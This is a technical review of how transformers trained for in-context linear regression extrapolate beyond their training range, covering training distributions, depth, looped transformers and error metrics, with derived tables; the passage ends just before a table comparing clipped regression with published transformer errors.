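In their 2024 paper, Naim and colleagues had already concluded that training on restricted intervals is needed for high accuracy but "inevitably hampers generalizability". Part of their evidence came from models trained on normal distributions with standard deviations of 1, 10 and 100, each tested on inputs and coefficients with standard deviations from 1 to 10.

The model trained at scale 10 was less accurate than the one trained at scale 1 on the smallest test functions, but it stayed accurate over a much wider range. The model trained at scale 100 did badly on small functions and improved as the test values grew. The largest test scale was only a tenth of its training scale.

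The loss of precision looks much smaller when we compare it with the size of the training data. If inputs and coefficients both come from a uniform distribution between −a and a, the average squared function value is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(cx+b)^2\big]=\frac{a^2}{3}\cdot\frac{a^2}{3}+\frac{a^2}{3}=\frac{a^4}{9}+\frac{a^2}{3},$$

where c is the slope and b the intercept. In the next table, only the MSE column comes from the paper. The other figures are calculations.

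| Training range | Average squared value in training | MSE at σ = 1 | MSE relative to training values | MSE relative to test values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 0.44 | 0.000009 | 0.00002 | 0.00002 |
| −5 to 5 | 78 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.02 |
| −10 to 10 | 1,144 | 0.13 | 0.0001 | 0.29 |
| −100 to 100 | about 11 million | 2,218 | 0.0002 | 5,000 |

The raw error grows by a factor of about 250 million from the first row to the last, but only by a factor of ten relative to the training values. Much of the lost precision therefore reflects the scale of the squared loss. An error of 0.3 adds the same amount to the squared loss whether the true value is 0.5 or 50, so training mostly on large values does little to make a model precise about small ones.

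This weakens the case for the word "inevitably", though it doesn't help anyone who needs good predictions for small functions. At σ = 1, the model trained between −10 and 10 has 29% of the error of always predicting zero, which is poor. A loss that measured errors relative to the size of each function, or training data with more small functions, might lead to a different trade-off.

The table may also understate a wide model's relative error on its own training distribution. Naim and colleagues measured these errors only on inputs between −1 and 1, while the averages in the second column cover the whole training range, and a wide model may make larger errors on larger inputs.

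A prompt containing only small inputs is also unlike the wide models' training prompts, even though each input lies inside the training range. When a model is trained on inputs between −5 and 5, nearly every prompt has inputs spread over that whole interval. The chance that all 41 inputs fall between −1 and 1 is 1 in 5⁴¹, or less than 1 in 10²⁸. Garg and colleagues found that shrinking all the inputs to a third made their 20-dimensional model worse than always predicting zero, so a cluster of small inputs may be difficult in itself.

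Naim and colleagues (2024) also varied the shape of the training distribution. They trained one model on a bimodal distribution, with half the draws from a normal distribution centred on −1 and half from one centred on 1. They trained another on a uniform distribution between −5 and 5. They tested the models on inputs between −1 and 1, using normally distributed coefficients with standard deviation σ.

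| Training distribution | 12 layers, σ = 1 | 12 layers, σ = 5 | 12 layers, σ = 10 | 12 layers, σ = 10, sorted | 6 layers, σ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard normal | 0.00 | 3.14 | 73.93 | 58.56 | 50.35 |
| Bimodal | 0.00 | 0.78 | 30.23 | 20.80 | 18.01 |
| Uniform, −5 to 5 | 0.00 | 1.92 | 64.39 | 53.48 | 15.07 |
| Always predicting zero | 1.52 | 30.81 | 128.52 | 128.52 | 128.52 |

Training on bimodal or uniform inputs gave lower error at larger σ than training on standard normal inputs, but width alone doesn't explain the ranking. With 12 layers, the bimodal distribution gave less than half the error of the uniform one at σ = 10, although its standard deviation of 1.4 is only about half as large. With 6 layers, the uniform distribution was slightly better. Because their order reverses with model size, these results are weak evidence for choosing one over the other, though the bimodal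 distribution did better than the standard normal at both sizes.

### More examples and longer training

A narrow training range also puts more examples into each part of it. Naim and colleagues tested whether accuracy in a region depends on the share of training examples there or on their absolute number. They trained one model on inputs between −1 and 1 for 100,000 steps and another on inputs between −5 and 5 for 500,000 steps. One fifth of the second model's inputs fall between −1 and 1, so both models were trained on about the same number of inputs in that interval. The results were similar to the earlier ones, and they concluded that the absolute number isn't the critical factor.

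The experiment equalises single inputs across the two models, but not functions. Each function has two coefficients, and only one in 25 of the second model's functions has both between −1 and 1. At 64 functions per step, the second model was trained on about 1.3 million of these small functions, compared with 6.4 million for the first. The absolute number of small functions could therefore still matter.

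Training for longer doesn't seem to help. In the later paper, Naim and colleagues measured the error on prompts inside the training range every 20,000 steps. It fell at first, then fluctuated within a narrow band. They infer that longer training is unlikely to improve extrapolation either, though this experiment didn't measure extrapolation.

The inference is reasonable, because extra training steps barely widen the range of inputs the model sees. With a uniform distribution, they don't widen it at all. With a standard normal distribution, the largest of the 1.3 billion inputs in a full run should be about 6.2, and training ten times as long would raise that to only about 6.5.

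### Gaps, sorted prompts and separate components

Training data can also have a gap in the middle of its range. In the earlier test of f(x) = 1.5x + 1.5, Naim and colleagues trained the model on coefficients between −1 and 0 or between 1 and 2, leaving out those between 0 and 1.

The model's failure in the gap is mainly evidence about missing inputs, because both coefficients of the test function lie between 1 and 2, outside the gap. A function such as 0.5x + 0.5, whose coefficients fall inside the gap, would test whether the model can handle coefficients missing from training. The labels have no gap, since different combinations of slope, intercept and input produce every value from −2 to 4.

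Another experiment removed nearly all combinations of slope and intercept. In basis-aligned training, the model saw constant functions and lines through the origin, but never a line with both a slope and an intercept. Any line is the sum of one function of each kind, so a model that had learned to add them would need nothing more. A second version used functions of the form

$$f(x)=r(\cos\theta+x\sin\theta)$$

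for several fixed angles θ, with a random multiplier r. This gave the model examples of several ratios between slope and intercept.

| Training functions | σ = 1 | σ = 2 | σ = 5 | σ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All lines | 0.000009 | 0.04 | 4.29 | 27.06 |
| Constants and lines through the origin | 0.11 | 1.16 | 10.19 | 44.91 |
| Several fixed ratios | 0.01 | 0.75 | 9.84 | 43.53 |

Neither version taught the model to handle all lines. When trained on the two components separately, the model had an error of 0.11 at σ = 1, a quarter of the zero baseline's error. A simple weighted average of nearby function values, one of Naim and colleagues' baselines, had an error of only 0.023. The model did worse even though every input and coefficient was ordinary in size.

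Training on several ratios was better, and part of its remaining error may come from the size of the test coefficients. If r lies between −1 and 1, the vector of slope and intercept has length at most 1 in training. About 21% of the test functions at σ = 1 exceed that length, because their coefficients lie in the corners of the square of possible values, outside the unit circle. Naim and colleagues warn that the errors at larger σ are not a clean test of extrapolation, since both models were already inaccurate before any shift.

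Reordering the examples worked better. The 2024 paper compares ordinary prompts with prompts whose inputs are sorted from smallest to largest. For the 12-layer models, sorting reduced the error at σ = 10 by 17% to 31%. At σ = 5 it slightly increased the error for two of the three models, so the benefit appears only far outside the training range.

Sorting may help because it trains the model to extrapolate over short distances. In a randomly ordered prompt, most queries lie between earlier inputs, whereas in a sorted prompt, every query lies to the right of all the earlier ones. The paper doesn't test this explanation. Even with sorting, the best 12-layer model had an error of 20.8 at σ = 10.

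### Functions that point in a new direction

So far, the only reliable way to make a model handle a wider range has been to train it on that range. However, training on part of the range can be enough when the functions are the same size and differ only in direction. A linear function with ten inputs has a weight vector w of ten numbers, and the direction of w represents how much each input contributes relative to the others.

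Goddard and colleagues trained 12 models using weight vectors of length 1 that lay within an angle φ of a central direction. φ ranged from 15° to 180° across the models, and at 180° every direction was allowed. They tested each model on narrow bands of directions, up to nearly opposite the central one.

Below about 120°, the models were accurate on directions from training and got worse beyond them. Above about 120°, they were about equally accurate in every direction, including those left out of training. When the researchers added noise to the function values, this change happened at about 135°.

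A 120° training region covers more of the possible directions than the angle suggests. In ten dimensions, most directions lie at close to right angles to any given one, so the region contains about 94% of them. A 45° region contains less than 1%, and models trained on it already did somewhat better on unseen directions than choosing the closest training direction would allow. High dimensions can't fully explain why the change came at about 120°, though, because it came at about the same angle with three inputs, where a 120° region covers only 75% of directions.

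The missing directions are also related to those in training, because reversing a weight vector only changes the sign of every label. A direction 175° from the centre is the reverse of one 5° from the centre, which was in every model's training range. A model that flipped its prediction whenever all the labels changed sign would therefore need no more than a 90° region. The trained models needed more, so they did not have this symmetry automatically. Above 90°, the training set begins to include both a function and its reverse, which may help the model learn the symmetry, though Goddard and colleagues don't test this.

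Goddard and colleagues trained 480 models with different angles and numbers of functions, and found that accuracy on unseen directions required both a wide angle and enough distinct functions. They also tested transformers on weight vectors that moved gradually from one training vector to another. With few training functions, the transformer did about as well as a method that picks the best-fitting training function. With more, it did better than that method on the vectors in between.

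A narrow training set has an advantage. Within their training directions, the specialised models beat least squares when the prompt contained few examples, because their training had already ruled out most functions. Least squares makes no such assumption, so it needs ten examples. This trade-off between precision and range doesn't depend on the scale of the loss.

The results also hold for some nonlinear functions. Goddard and colleagues trained models on functions computed by small ReLU networks with three inputs and 12 weights, and again found a fairly sudden change. The change occurred at about 60° when they drew all 12 weights as one vector of fixed length, and at about 135° when they drew the two layers separately.

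Goddard and colleagues also tested their models on longer and shorter weight vectors, which make the function larger or smaller, while keeping the test directions within the angle used for training. Models trained with φ of at least about 45° remained accurate for lengths below 1 but not above 1. This fits Garg and colleagues' earlier finding that shrinking the weights does little harm.

In the experiments on straight lines, the direction is the ratio of slope to intercept, and coefficients drawn uniformly between −1 and 1 already cover every ratio. Widening the range to ±10 adds larger functions but no new directions, so we can't expect more variety of the kind Goddard and colleagues studied to fix the failure to extrapolate.

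### Combining directions

The training directions can form separate regions. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of In-Context Learning* (Kwon, Xu and colleagues, 2025) studied training sets made of separate subspaces. A subspace is a set of vectors closed under addition and multiplication by numbers, such as a plane through the origin. The span of two subspaces contains every sum of one vector from each, so it includes many functions that are in neither.

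Their main results concern a single layer of linear attention. Suppose all the training weight vectors come from one r-dimensional subspace, and the test vectors come from a subspace tilted by an angle θ. With long prompts and no noise, the expected squared error approaches

$$r\sin^2\theta.$$

The trained layer in effect projects each test vector onto the training subspace and drops the part perpendicular to it. Dividing the error by the average squared label, r, gives a normalised error of sin²θ. This is 25% at 30° and 100% at 90°, where the model does no better than predicting zero.

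If a transformer is instead trained on two subspaces at right angles to each other, its error on any test subspace between them can be made as small as desired with long enough prompts. The same holds for more than two subspaces. This happens even though a randomly drawn training function almost always lies in one of the individual subspaces.

A single linear-attention layer can't specialise in each subspace separately. Its prediction is linear in w, the coefficient vector of the linear function, so its expected squared error depends on the training functions only through the average of wwᵀ. A half-and-half mixture of the two subspaces has the same average as a suitable normal distribution over their whole span, so both lead to the same trained weights.

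The guarantee can require very long prompts. With r = 5 and no noise, the theorem's formula requires more than 1,089 examples to bring the error below 1% of the average squared label. Least squares needs 20 examples in the 20-dimensional setting of the paper's experiments.

Kwon and colleagues found the same pattern in a six-layer GPT-2-style model. Its error depended on the angle as predicted when it was trained on one subspace, but fell nearly to zero at every angle when it was trained on two and the prompt was long enough. They suggest that in many reported successes outside the training distribution, the test functions were in the span of the training functions. In the main experiment of Garg and colleagues, the training weights came from a normal distribution in all 20 dimensions, so the span included every linear function.

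This appears to conflict with the basis-aligned experiment. Constants and lines through the origin are two one-dimensional subspaces that together span the set of all lines, but the 12-layer model of Naim and colleagues did not learn to combine them. Yadlowsky and colleagues' model also failed on sums of a line and a wave, and the baseline of Zhang, Wang and colleagues did badly on sums of waves with different frequencies.

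Unlike a single linear layer, a deep transformer can identify a prompt's family and use a method that suits only that family. When the model trains on separate families, this works at least as well as a general method, so being able to handle sums of functions from different families does not lower the training loss. Whether a deep model combines the families or chooses between them may depend on details of the data and the training run.

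Kwon and colleagues also report success with curved functions, including three cosines of different frequencies on the interval from 0 to 1. After training on multiples of each cosine separately, their model had a negligible error on mixtures of all three. But each prompt contained 150 examples, so many that copying the value of the nearest one would give an error of only about 0.2% of the average squared value, even for the highest-frequency cosine. The model could therefore have done well on the mixtures without learning to add cosines. The 20-dimensional linear experiment is stronger evidence, because nearby examples help little there.

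### Varied functions, but the same inputs

When the output is a list of numbers, variety has to meet a further condition. Cole, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning of Linear Systems*, trained a layer of linear attention to predict y = Bx, where x and y are vectors and the matrix B changes from prompt to prompt. If the inputs have unit variance and no correlations, a long prompt leads to the prediction

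$$\hat y=PBQx,$$

where P and Q are matrices of trained weights. The natural solution sets both to the identity matrix, which is correct for every B.

But if the training matrices are all diagonal, other solutions fit equally well. Suppose P has 1 and 2 on its diagonal, and Q has 1 and ½. Then

$$P\begin{pmatrix}b_{11}&b_{12}\\b_{21}&b_{22}\end{pmatrix}Q=\begin{pmatrix}b_{11}&\tfrac12 b_{12}\\2b_{21}&b_{22}\end{pmatrix}.$$

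For a diagonal matrix, b₁₂ and b₂₁ are zero and the prediction is exact. For other matrices, one of these predicted entries is half its correct value and the other is twice its correct value. More training on diagonal matrices can't correct this, because the training error is already zero.

Cole and colleagues call a training distribution diverse relative to a test distribution if every solution that is optimal for the first is also optimal for the second. When the training distribution is diverse in this sense, the error on new matrices goes to zero as the amount of data grows. To show what happens without diversity, they trained two models on multiples of the identity matrix, an even narrower class than the diagonal matrices. How well the models generalised depended on their initial weights. The model that started near the natural solution worked on more varied matrices, but the one that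 started near another exact solution did not.

In the same paper, Cole and colleagues trained a model on varied matrices and uncorrelated inputs, and found that it tolerated changes in the matrices much better than changes in the inputs. When they changed the distribution of the matrices, the error still fell towards its usual level as the prompts grew longer. When they introduced correlations between the inputs, longer prompts did not correct the predictions, because the trained weights depend on the covariance of the training inputs. When they applied the method to a differential equation, the model could likewise handle new coefficients but not a new distribution of source terms, which act as the inputs.

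Training may explain much of this difference. Each prompt has a new function, so the model has to adapt to it, but the inputs always come from the same distribution, so the model can build that distribution into its weights without increasing its training loss. Widening the distribution for all prompts at once still leaves it the same in every prompt, which may be why even the models trained on wide ranges have trouble with clusters of small inputs.

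More varied training inputs helped in one experiment. Goddard and colleagues reversed their set-up, using weight vectors in every direction and restricting the training inputs to directions within an angle φ of the centre. When φ exceeded about 105°, their models also became accurate for inputs in unseen directions, although the change was much less clear-cut than for weight vectors. Goddard and colleagues suggest that too little input diversity may explain why Ahuja and Lopez-Paz found that transformers fail when the input distribution moves far from its training position. Their own experiment only partly supports this, because it changed only the direction of the inputs, whereas Ahuja and Lopez-Paz's shift also made them longer.

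## Do deeper models extrapolate further?

Deeper transformers follow straight lines somewhat further outside the training range, but even the deepest ones in these experiments eventually fail. The clearest evidence comes from a 2024 paper by Naim and colleagues, who trained models of many sizes on normally distributed data, then tested them after widening only the distribution of the coefficients, to a standard deviation of σ. The paper includes two groups of models that differ only in depth, whereas size comparisons often change the number of layers, the number of attention heads and the width all at once.

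The models in the first four rows below have 4 heads and a width of 64, and those in the next two have 8 heads and a width of 256. The last column gives a calculation of how far each model gets before its error exceeds a tenth of the error from always predicting zero.

| Layers | MSE, σ = 3 | MSE, σ = 5 | MSE, σ = 10 | Largest whole σ with error below 10% of predicting zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
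| 1 | 2.7 | 19.9 | 131.2 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 7.5 | 119.4 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 5.5 | 100.4 | 4 |
| 6 | 0.5 | 4.6 | 87.9 | 5 |
| 12 (wider, more heads) | 0.3 | 2.9 | 73.5 | 5 |
| 18 (wider, more heads) | 0.2 | 2.8 | 64.6 | 6 |
| Always predicting zero | 19.2 | 52.2 | 199.3 | – |

Deeper models extrapolate further before they fail. Among the narrow models, going from one layer to six reduces the error by 77% at σ = 5 but by only 33% at σ = 10, so the relative benefit shrinks far from the training range. Most of the gain at σ = 5 comes from the second layer.

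Going from 12 layers to 18 reduces the error by 3% at σ = 5 and by 12% at σ = 10. These differences are small, and the paper doesn't report how much the error varies between training runs. At σ = 10, the 18-layer model still has about 16 times the error of averaging the three nearest examples.

Naim and colleagues also trained 3-layer and 6-layer models of the same width on other distributions, and tested them on inputs between −1 and 1. At σ = 10, the 6-layer model's error was 7% lower with normal training data, 21% lower with bimodal data and 15% lower with uniform data between −5 and 5. The choice of training data mattered much more. The 3-layer model trained on uniform data had an error of 17.8, about a third of the 50.4 for the 6-layer model trained on normal data.

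The same table lists higher errors for the 12-layer models than for the 6-layer ones, which seems to contradict the main result. But the 12-layer model trained on normal data has almost the same error in this table (73.9) as in the one above (73.5), even though narrower test inputs should make the function values smaller. Its row may therefore come from a test with different inputs, so the higher errors are weak evidence against larger models.

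### Heads, width and boundary values

More heads usually help too. With three layers and a width of 64, going from one head to four lowered the error from 8.2 to 5.5 at σ = 5 and from 113.2 to 100.4 at σ = 10. With a single layer, two heads did slightly worse than one, but four did better. In GPT-2-style models the heads divide the width between them, so these gains don't come from extra weights. No two models in the paper differ only in width, so its separate effect is unknown.

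Larger models also level off slightly later. On f(x) = 10x, a 12-layer model levelled off at about ±13.7 and a 6-layer model at about ±12, so the larger one followed the line to about x = 1.37 instead of x = 1.2. It was also four times as wide and had twice as many heads, so depth may not be the reason. Extra layers can't remove the limit that the final normalisation puts on the output.

### Models with only attention or only MLPs

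The models' ability to fit lines seems to come mostly from the attention layers. In the 2024 paper, a 12-layer model without MLPs nearly matched the full model, with errors of 3.9 against 3.1 at σ = 5 and 79.1 against 73.9 at σ = 10.

Shallow attention-only models did much worse. Adding a third layer to a two-layer model with 8 heads lowered the error at σ = 5 only from 18.6 to 18.2. Always predicting zero would give an error of 30.8. A three-layer model with 4 heads had an error of 24.2. The extra heads therefore mattered more than the extra layer in these small models, although Naim and colleagues conclude from all their models that layers matter more.

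In their later paper, Naim and colleagues trained attention-only models with two layers and eight heads on coefficients and inputs between −1 and 1. The table compares these models' errors under coefficient shift with those of the full 12-layer models.

| Model | Lines, σ = 2 | Lines, σ = 5 | Lines, σ = 10 | Cubics, σ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers, attention only | 0.03 | 6.3 | 39.2 | 46.5 |
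| Twelve layers, with MLPs | 0.04 | 4.3 | 27.1 | 29.0 |

Just outside the training range, the small and large models are about equally accurate on lines. At σ = 10, the small model has 88% of the error of always predicting zero, compared with 61% for the large one. The small model has ten fewer layers and no MLPs. Removing only the MLPs made little difference in the 2024 tests, so the missing layers probably explain most of the gap.

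Models with only MLP layers failed even inside the training range. Without attention, no information about the examples can reach the query, so the best the model can do is predict the average function value. The set regressor avoids this problem by averaging over the examples.

### Other evidence on model size

In the first study of model size, Garg and colleagues (2022) found that larger models gained more on unfamiliar prompts than on ordinary ones. They compared models with 3, 6 and 12 layers on linear functions of up to 50 inputs, training each model three times with different random seeds. The larger models usually had considerably lower errors when the inputs varied much more in some directions than in others, or when the query fell in a different orthant from the examples, even where their advantage on ordinary prompts was small.

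These results don't isolate the effect of depth, because the 12-layer model also had four times the width and four times as many heads as the 3-layer one. They also concern the shape of the input distribution, not its overall size.

Naim and colleagues contrast their results with those of Giannou, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?*, where larger models did not do better. Giannou and colleagues report this effect briefly, in a figure caption, where they write that models with 5 layers "seem to perform better" than those with 7, 10 or 12 outside the training distribution, though not inside it.

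Giannou and colleagues tested a query shift, whereas the 2024 table by Naim and colleagues reports results for a coefficient shift. Giannou and colleagues used linear attention with LayerNorm on functions of ten inputs. They kept the function and the rest of the query fixed and moved one coordinate of the query outside the range ±14.9, which covers at least 99% of its training values.

Training difficulties may also have held back the deeper models. For linear attention without LayerNorm, Giannou and colleagues found no significant improvement beyond four layers, which they attribute to limitations in training. They add that nobody has yet identified the best way to train linear transformers with more than five or six layers. Their result is a reason not to assume that depth always helps, but it doesn't show that depth itself harms extrapolation.

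### Layers as steps of an algorithm

Naim and colleagues suggest that extra layers help by giving the model more memory for sequences similar to the prompt. Theoretical work offers a different explanation, in which each layer performs one step of an algorithm that gradually improves the fit.

The idea is easiest to see with linear attention and lines through the origin, f(x) = ax. Let s be the average squared input in the context. The model starts with a slope estimate of zero, and each layer takes one gradient-descent step. A step of size η multiplies the remaining error in the slope by 1 − ηs, so after L layers the error is

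$$a\,(1-\eta_1 s)(1-\eta_2 s)\cdots(1-\eta_L s).$$

Each layer reduces the error if ηs is between 0 and 2 and increases it if ηs is greater than 2.

Depth can therefore help or harm under an input shift. In *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression*, Bordelon, Letey and Pehlevan (2025) study linear attention with the same weights in every layer. They show that one layer is enough when every training prompt has the same input distribution and the context is long. The model stores the spread of the training inputs in its weights and sets η to 1 divided by that spread, which removes all the error in one step. More layers would help only with short contexts.

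Their formula for new input distributions shows what happens when the stored value is wrong. For a line through the origin, multiplying all the inputs by σ gives

$$\text{NMSE}=(1-\sigma^2)^{2L}.$$

The table gives values calculated from this formula.

| Inputs multiplied by | 1 layer | 4 layers | 12 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.10 | 0.001 |
| 1.2 | 0.19 | 0.001 | 0.000000003 |
| 1.5 | 1.6 | 6.0 | 212 |
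| 2 | 9 | 6,561 | 280 billion |

Extra layers correct a moderate error in the stored value, but they amplify it when the inputs are scaled up by more than √2, or about 1.41. Standard transformers don't fail this badly. When Garg and colleagues tripled the inputs to their 12-layer model, its error was only 6% of the error from always predicting zero, whereas the formula would give an NMSE above 10²¹. The model must therefore be doing something other than repeating a fixed gradient step.

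The theory also doesn't explain why depth helped in the 2024 experiments. The slope a doesn't appear in the factors 1 − ηs, so a model that worked this way would be scale equivariant at any depth.

Depth helps more when the training inputs vary from prompt to prompt. Bordelon and colleagues also trained models on inputs whose directions of greatest spread changed with every prompt. The weights then can't store one value that works for every prompt, and deeper models do better even with unlimited context. More varied inputs can therefore force the model to use its layers for a general procedure.

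### How many layers does a range of input sizes require?

*On the Role of Depth and Looping for In-Context Learning* (Gatmiry, Saunshi and colleagues, 2024) considers inputs whose variance in any direction can lie anywhere between 1 and κ, so a larger κ allows more varied inputs. For linear attention restricted to gradient-like steps, the paper proves that the number of layers must grow in proportion to √κ. Doubling the size of the largest inputs quadruples κ, so the model needs about twice as many layers. Without the restriction to gradient-like steps, the required number of layers grows only like log κ.

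A related result limits how far a model of any fixed depth can extrapolate. For every restricted model with L layers and every noiseless linear problem, multiplying the context inputs and labels by some factor between 1 and 36L² makes the prediction wrong by at least 25%. For 12 layers, the upper end of this interval is 5,184. This happens because the product above is a polynomial in s that equals a when s = 0, and such a polynomial can't stay close to zero over an unlimited range. More layers can extend the range, but no finite number gives these models distribution-independent learning. The proof covers linear and ReLU attention, but not softmax attention.

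The logarithmic rate is possible because layers can implement a faster algorithm than gradient descent. Giannou and colleagues construct a transformer that uses T + 3 layers to perform T steps of Newton's iteration, a method for inverting matrices. In one dimension, each step squares the relative error, so an error of 0.1 becomes 0.01 and then 0.0001. But the starting value must suit the size of the inputs. If the inputs are too large for it, the relative error starts above 1 and squaring makes it grow.

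### Looped transformers

A looped transformer applies the same layer, or block of layers, several times instead of learning separate weights for each layer. Gatmiry and colleagues show that looped models can also reach the logarithmic rate and that sharing weights can make them more robust.

Different layers of an ordinary model can specialise in different input sizes, which is a weakness. Suppose half the training prompts have s = 1 and half have s = 10. A 12-layer model can reach zero training error by using η = 1 in eleven layers and η = 0.1 in the last, because one factor in the product is then zero for either kind of prompt. A looped model must use the same η in every layer, and the best compromise is about 0.17. The table shows the remaining error, calculated from the product, as a multiple of the true slope.

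| Average squared input s | Ordinary model, 12 layers | Looped model, 12 loops |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (in training) | 0 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 2.1 million | 0.00000000002 |
| 10 (in training) | 0 | 0.03 |
| 20 | over 100 trillion | 58,000 |

The ordinary model predicts perfectly at the two training values of s but fails at s = 5, halfway between them. The looped model is slightly inaccurate at the training values but works throughout the interval.

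Gatmiry and colleagues prove a general version of this contrast. For some training distributions, the test error of an ordinary model with the lowest possible training error grows at least in proportion to 9^(L−1), even though the test inputs stay within the training range. Looped models with the lowest possible training error remain accurate on other distributions within a slightly narrower range, if training includes enough inputs near the top of the range in every direction.

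The result for ordinary models shows that a bad solution exists, but not that training produces it. Gatmiry and colleagues therefore trained ordinary and looped models on 2, 5 or 9 input variances between 1 and 8, and tested them on variances up to 0.5 away from the training values. The looped models were more robust in every case, and the difference was clearest with two training values.

This robustness mainly helps with gaps in the training data. At s = 20, twice the largest training value in the example, the looped model also fails, though less badly. The experiments also provide no evidence about coefficient shift, because restricted linear attention is scale equivariant whether or not it is looped.

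### Running more loops than in training

A looped model can also run more loops at test time without new weights. In the gradient-descent picture, this helps when the inputs are smaller than in training. With inputs at half their training size, each loop cuts the slope error to 75% of its previous value, so 3% of the original error remains after 12 loops and 0.1% after 24. If the inputs are more than about 1.41 times their training size, extra loops make the prediction worse.

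The context examples can show which case applies. Gatmiry and colleagues prove that for linear attention, the prediction is accurate once the remaining errors on the context examples are small enough. A model could therefore stop at that point instead of after a fixed number of layers.

Later work has found similar limits on other tasks. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers*, trained a looped model to decide which points in a network are connected. After training with three loops on paths of four points, it solved paths of 16 points with six loops, but failed with too few or too many. Each loop spreads information further along the path, but it also repeats a small bias from training that eventually creates false connections. Yang and colleagues prove that only a finite range of loop counts works, and that training with more loops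 widens this range.

Looped models can also vary widely between training runs. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026) tests them on adding binary numbers longer than those in training. Ordinary transformers with 3 and 60 layers both lost accuracy sharply beyond the training lengths. The best looped models stayed accurate on much longer numbers, but others failed just beyond the training lengths. The standard deviation of accuracy on longer numbers was 0.087 or 0.122 for the looped models, depending on how the researchers set the number of loops, and less than 0.01 for the ordinary transformers.

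Normalising each step may prevent some of these failures. *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) trains a single layer to fit a rule that separates two classes of examples, then applies that layer repeatedly. On inputs from several new distributions, the looped model closely followed normalised gradient descent, which adjusts each step for the size of the gradient, and did better than ordinary gradient descent. *Looped Transformers with Layer Normalization Provably Learn the Power Method* (2026) proves a related result for finding the directions in which data vary most. With LayerNorm, the error shrinks exponentially with the number of loops, even on new input distributions. But the theorem requires every test input to have length 1, so it doesn't cover inputs larger than those in training.

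## How much of the reported failure depends on how it is measured?

Comparisons of training ranges, architectures and depths usually use one number per test, the mean squared error (MSE). Naim and colleagues trained a 12-layer model on straight lines, with inputs and coefficients between −1 and 1. Its MSE rises from 0.04 at σ = 2 to 27 at σ = 10, a nearly 700-fold increase. Its normalized MSE (NMSE) rises from 0.02 to 0.65 over the same range, or about 30-fold. The MSE curve gets steeper as σ grows, while the NMSE curve begins to flatten.

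### What the two scores measure

The two scores differ because the test functions get larger. When a and b are uniform between −σ and σ, the averages of a² and b² are both σ²/3. The average of x² is 1/3 for inputs between −1 and 1, and the cross term 2abx averages to zero. The average squared function value is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(ax+b)^2\big]=\frac{\sigma^2}{3}\cdot\frac13+\frac{\sigma^2}{3}=\frac{4\sigma^2}{9}.$$

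The mean squared target value grows 25-fold between σ = 2 and σ = 10, so a method that was always wrong by the same percentage would have an MSE 25 times as high at σ = 10. The remaining increase, a factor of about 27, is a real loss of relative accuracy.

If a model's output has an upper limit, its predictions eventually become negligible compared with the true values, and its NMSE approaches 1. The NMSE curve therefore levels off even though the predictions keep getting further from the true values.

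Neither score shows what kind of error a model makes. Suppose a model always predicted 22% of the correct answer. Its NMSE would be (1 − 0.22)², or 0.61, and its MSE at σ = 10 would be 27.0, almost exactly the measured value. But its predictions would be perfectly correlated with the true values, and multiplying them by a constant would correct them all.

In a similar case from materials science, *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials* (Li, Rubungo and colleagues, 2024) tested models that predict the energy of compounds, leaving one chemical element out of the training data at a time. The best model had a poor R² on compounds containing hydrogen or oxygen because it systematically overestimated their energies. Its predictions still had a correlation with the true values of 0.7 for hydrogen and 0.9 for oxygen, so the model could still be useful for ranking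 compounds. The published tables for in-context regression don't include correlations, so readers can't tell from them whether the predictions are too small or unrelated to the answer.

### Familiar functions in a wider test range

Widening the coefficient range adds unfamiliar functions to the test but keeps the familiar ones. The table shows calculated shares for a model trained on coefficients and inputs between −1 and 1.

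| σ | Functions with both coefficients in the training range | Functions whose values all stay between −2 and 2 | Single function values between −2 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 50% | 88% |
| 3 | 11% | 22% | 64% |
| 5 | 4% | 8% | 39% |
| 10 | 1% | 2% | 20% |

At σ = 2, only one function value in eight is larger than any the training data could contain, and half of the prompts contain no such value. A model that failed on every value above 2 would still look nearly perfect if judged by its median error.

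The published averages are enough to calculate the error without the smaller functions. At σ = 10, a quarter of the functions have both coefficients between −5 and 5, and their published average error is 4.29. The overall average is 27.06, so the other three quarters must average about 35. At σ = 3, excluding the functions already covered by σ = 2 raises the average error from 0.62 to about 1.1.

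At large σ, however, including the familiar functions hardly changes the relative error. The NMSE, which is the mean squared error divided by the mean squared value of the same functions, is 0.62 for the outer three quarters and 0.61 for the whole set. Functions with large values dominate both averages, so the familiar functions have little influence on the result. Mixing familiar and unfamiliar functions therefore matters most just outside the training range, and for scores that count failures instead of averaging squares.

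Other fields avoid the problem by testing on separate ranges. *SURFACEBENCH* (2025), a benchmark for finding equations that describe surfaces, fits models on inputs from −5 to 5 and tests them only on inputs from −10 to −5 and from 5 to 10. *Uncertainty-Aware Extrapolation in Bayesian Oblique Trees* (2026) trains on a linear function of three inputs, each between 0 and 1, and uses three test sets, with inputs from 0 to 1, from 0.8 to 1.5, and from 1.3 to 2.0. In the second set, more than a quarter of each input's range overlaps with training, but only about 2% of points have all three inputs inside the training range.

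### Perfect regression with a ceiling

Under coefficient shift, the transformer's error on straight lines was close to the lowest possible for predictions between −2 and 2. Clipped regression, an exact fit cut off at those limits, reaches this minimum, and its error follows from a short calculation. Write c = ax and s = σ − 2, with σ at least 2. For a fixed positive c, the true value c + b is uniform between c − σ and c + σ. Values above 2 contribute

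$$\frac{1}{2\sigma}\int_{2}^{\,c+\sigma}(y-2)^2\,dy=\frac{(s+c)^3}{6\sigma}$$

to the expected squared error. Values below −2 contribute (s − c)³/(6σ) if c is smaller than s, and nothing otherwise. Negative values of c give the same result by symmetry, so the total is

$$\text{MSE}=\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(s+|c|)^3\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[\max(s-|c|,0)^3\big]}{6\sigma}.$$

At σ = 2, s is zero and the formula reduces to one twelfth of the average of |c|³. That average is 0.5, so the error is 0.042. The table compares the calculated errors of clipped regression with the published errors of the transformer.

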